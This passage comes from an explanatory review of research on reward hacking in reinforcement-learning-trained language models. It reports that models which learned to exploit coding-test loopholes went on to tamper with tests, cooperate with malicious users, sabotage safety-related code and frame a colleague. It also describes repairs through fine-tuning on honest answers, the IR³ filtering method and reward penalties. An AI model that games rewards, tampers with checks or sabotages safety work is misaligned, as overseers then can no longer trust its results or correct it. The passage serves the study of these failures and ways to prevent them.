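Changing the system prompt also weakened it. The rate reached 97.9% in some runs when training and testing used the same system prompt, but the same model's rate fell to 13.0% in testing without one.

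These results make hidden transmission less worrying for cycles that update every weight. They don't rule it out, since Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The teacher's preference also came from a prompt, whereas the RL model's habits are in its weights.

### From exploits to wider misbehaviour

Learning to exploit a reward may lead a model to other bad behaviour. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude models by RL in coding environments with known loopholes. According to Khalifa and colleagues, models that learned the exploits then cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated tests.

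Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. In one version, they fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the exploits, then on ordinary instructions, before running RL. For comparison, they ran the same RL with the loopholes closed.

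The two Olmo models learned to exploit the tests, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often the Olmo models then misbehaved in two runs each:

| Model | Average over misbehaviour tests | Test about framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% |
| Olmo 32B | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% |

One test accounts for most of the effect. The increase was clear in the larger model but less clear in the smaller one, where misbehaviour also rose in the comparison run. When another version added hints about the exploits to the prompts, all four models learned to cheat, but misbehaviour fell in the largest GPT-OSS model. Exploits can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not reliably.

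In this experiment, SFT came before RL, and no further training followed the RL. It is not known whether SFT on trajectories from the RL stage would pass on the wider misbehaviour as well as the exploits.

### Using SFT to remove a habit

SFT can also reduce cheating. In one run of the GPT-4o-mini experiment, the model cheated less than before after training on the same kind of honest answers with the system prompt left in place. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often, also cheated less after training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers, even without the prompt. Whether such data help or harm may therefore depend on how often the model cheats before training.

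*IR³* (2026) proposes a similar repair for models that have already been through RL. The method estimates how much of each response's reward comes from exploits, then fine-tunes the model on the responses that score well without them. This is possible because the model doesn't exploit its reward in every response. The method can remove only exploits that the estimate detects.

Repairing exploits early requires less change to the model. Fitting the filtered responses requires a KL divergence of 0.33 nats when 28% of responses are exploits, but 1.90 nats when 85% are. Clean examples also become scarcer as exploits become more common, particularly on hard problems, where the model may have no honest solution to learn from.

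RL can also correct the habit if engineers can detect it. When Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for tampering, cheating fell below 20% and honest performance kept improving. A strict instruction in the prompt suppressed cheating faster, but honest success fell to zero. Engineers need a detector throughout RL to apply the penalty, whereas they can clean the SFT data with one thorough check before the next phase, because the dataset is fixed.
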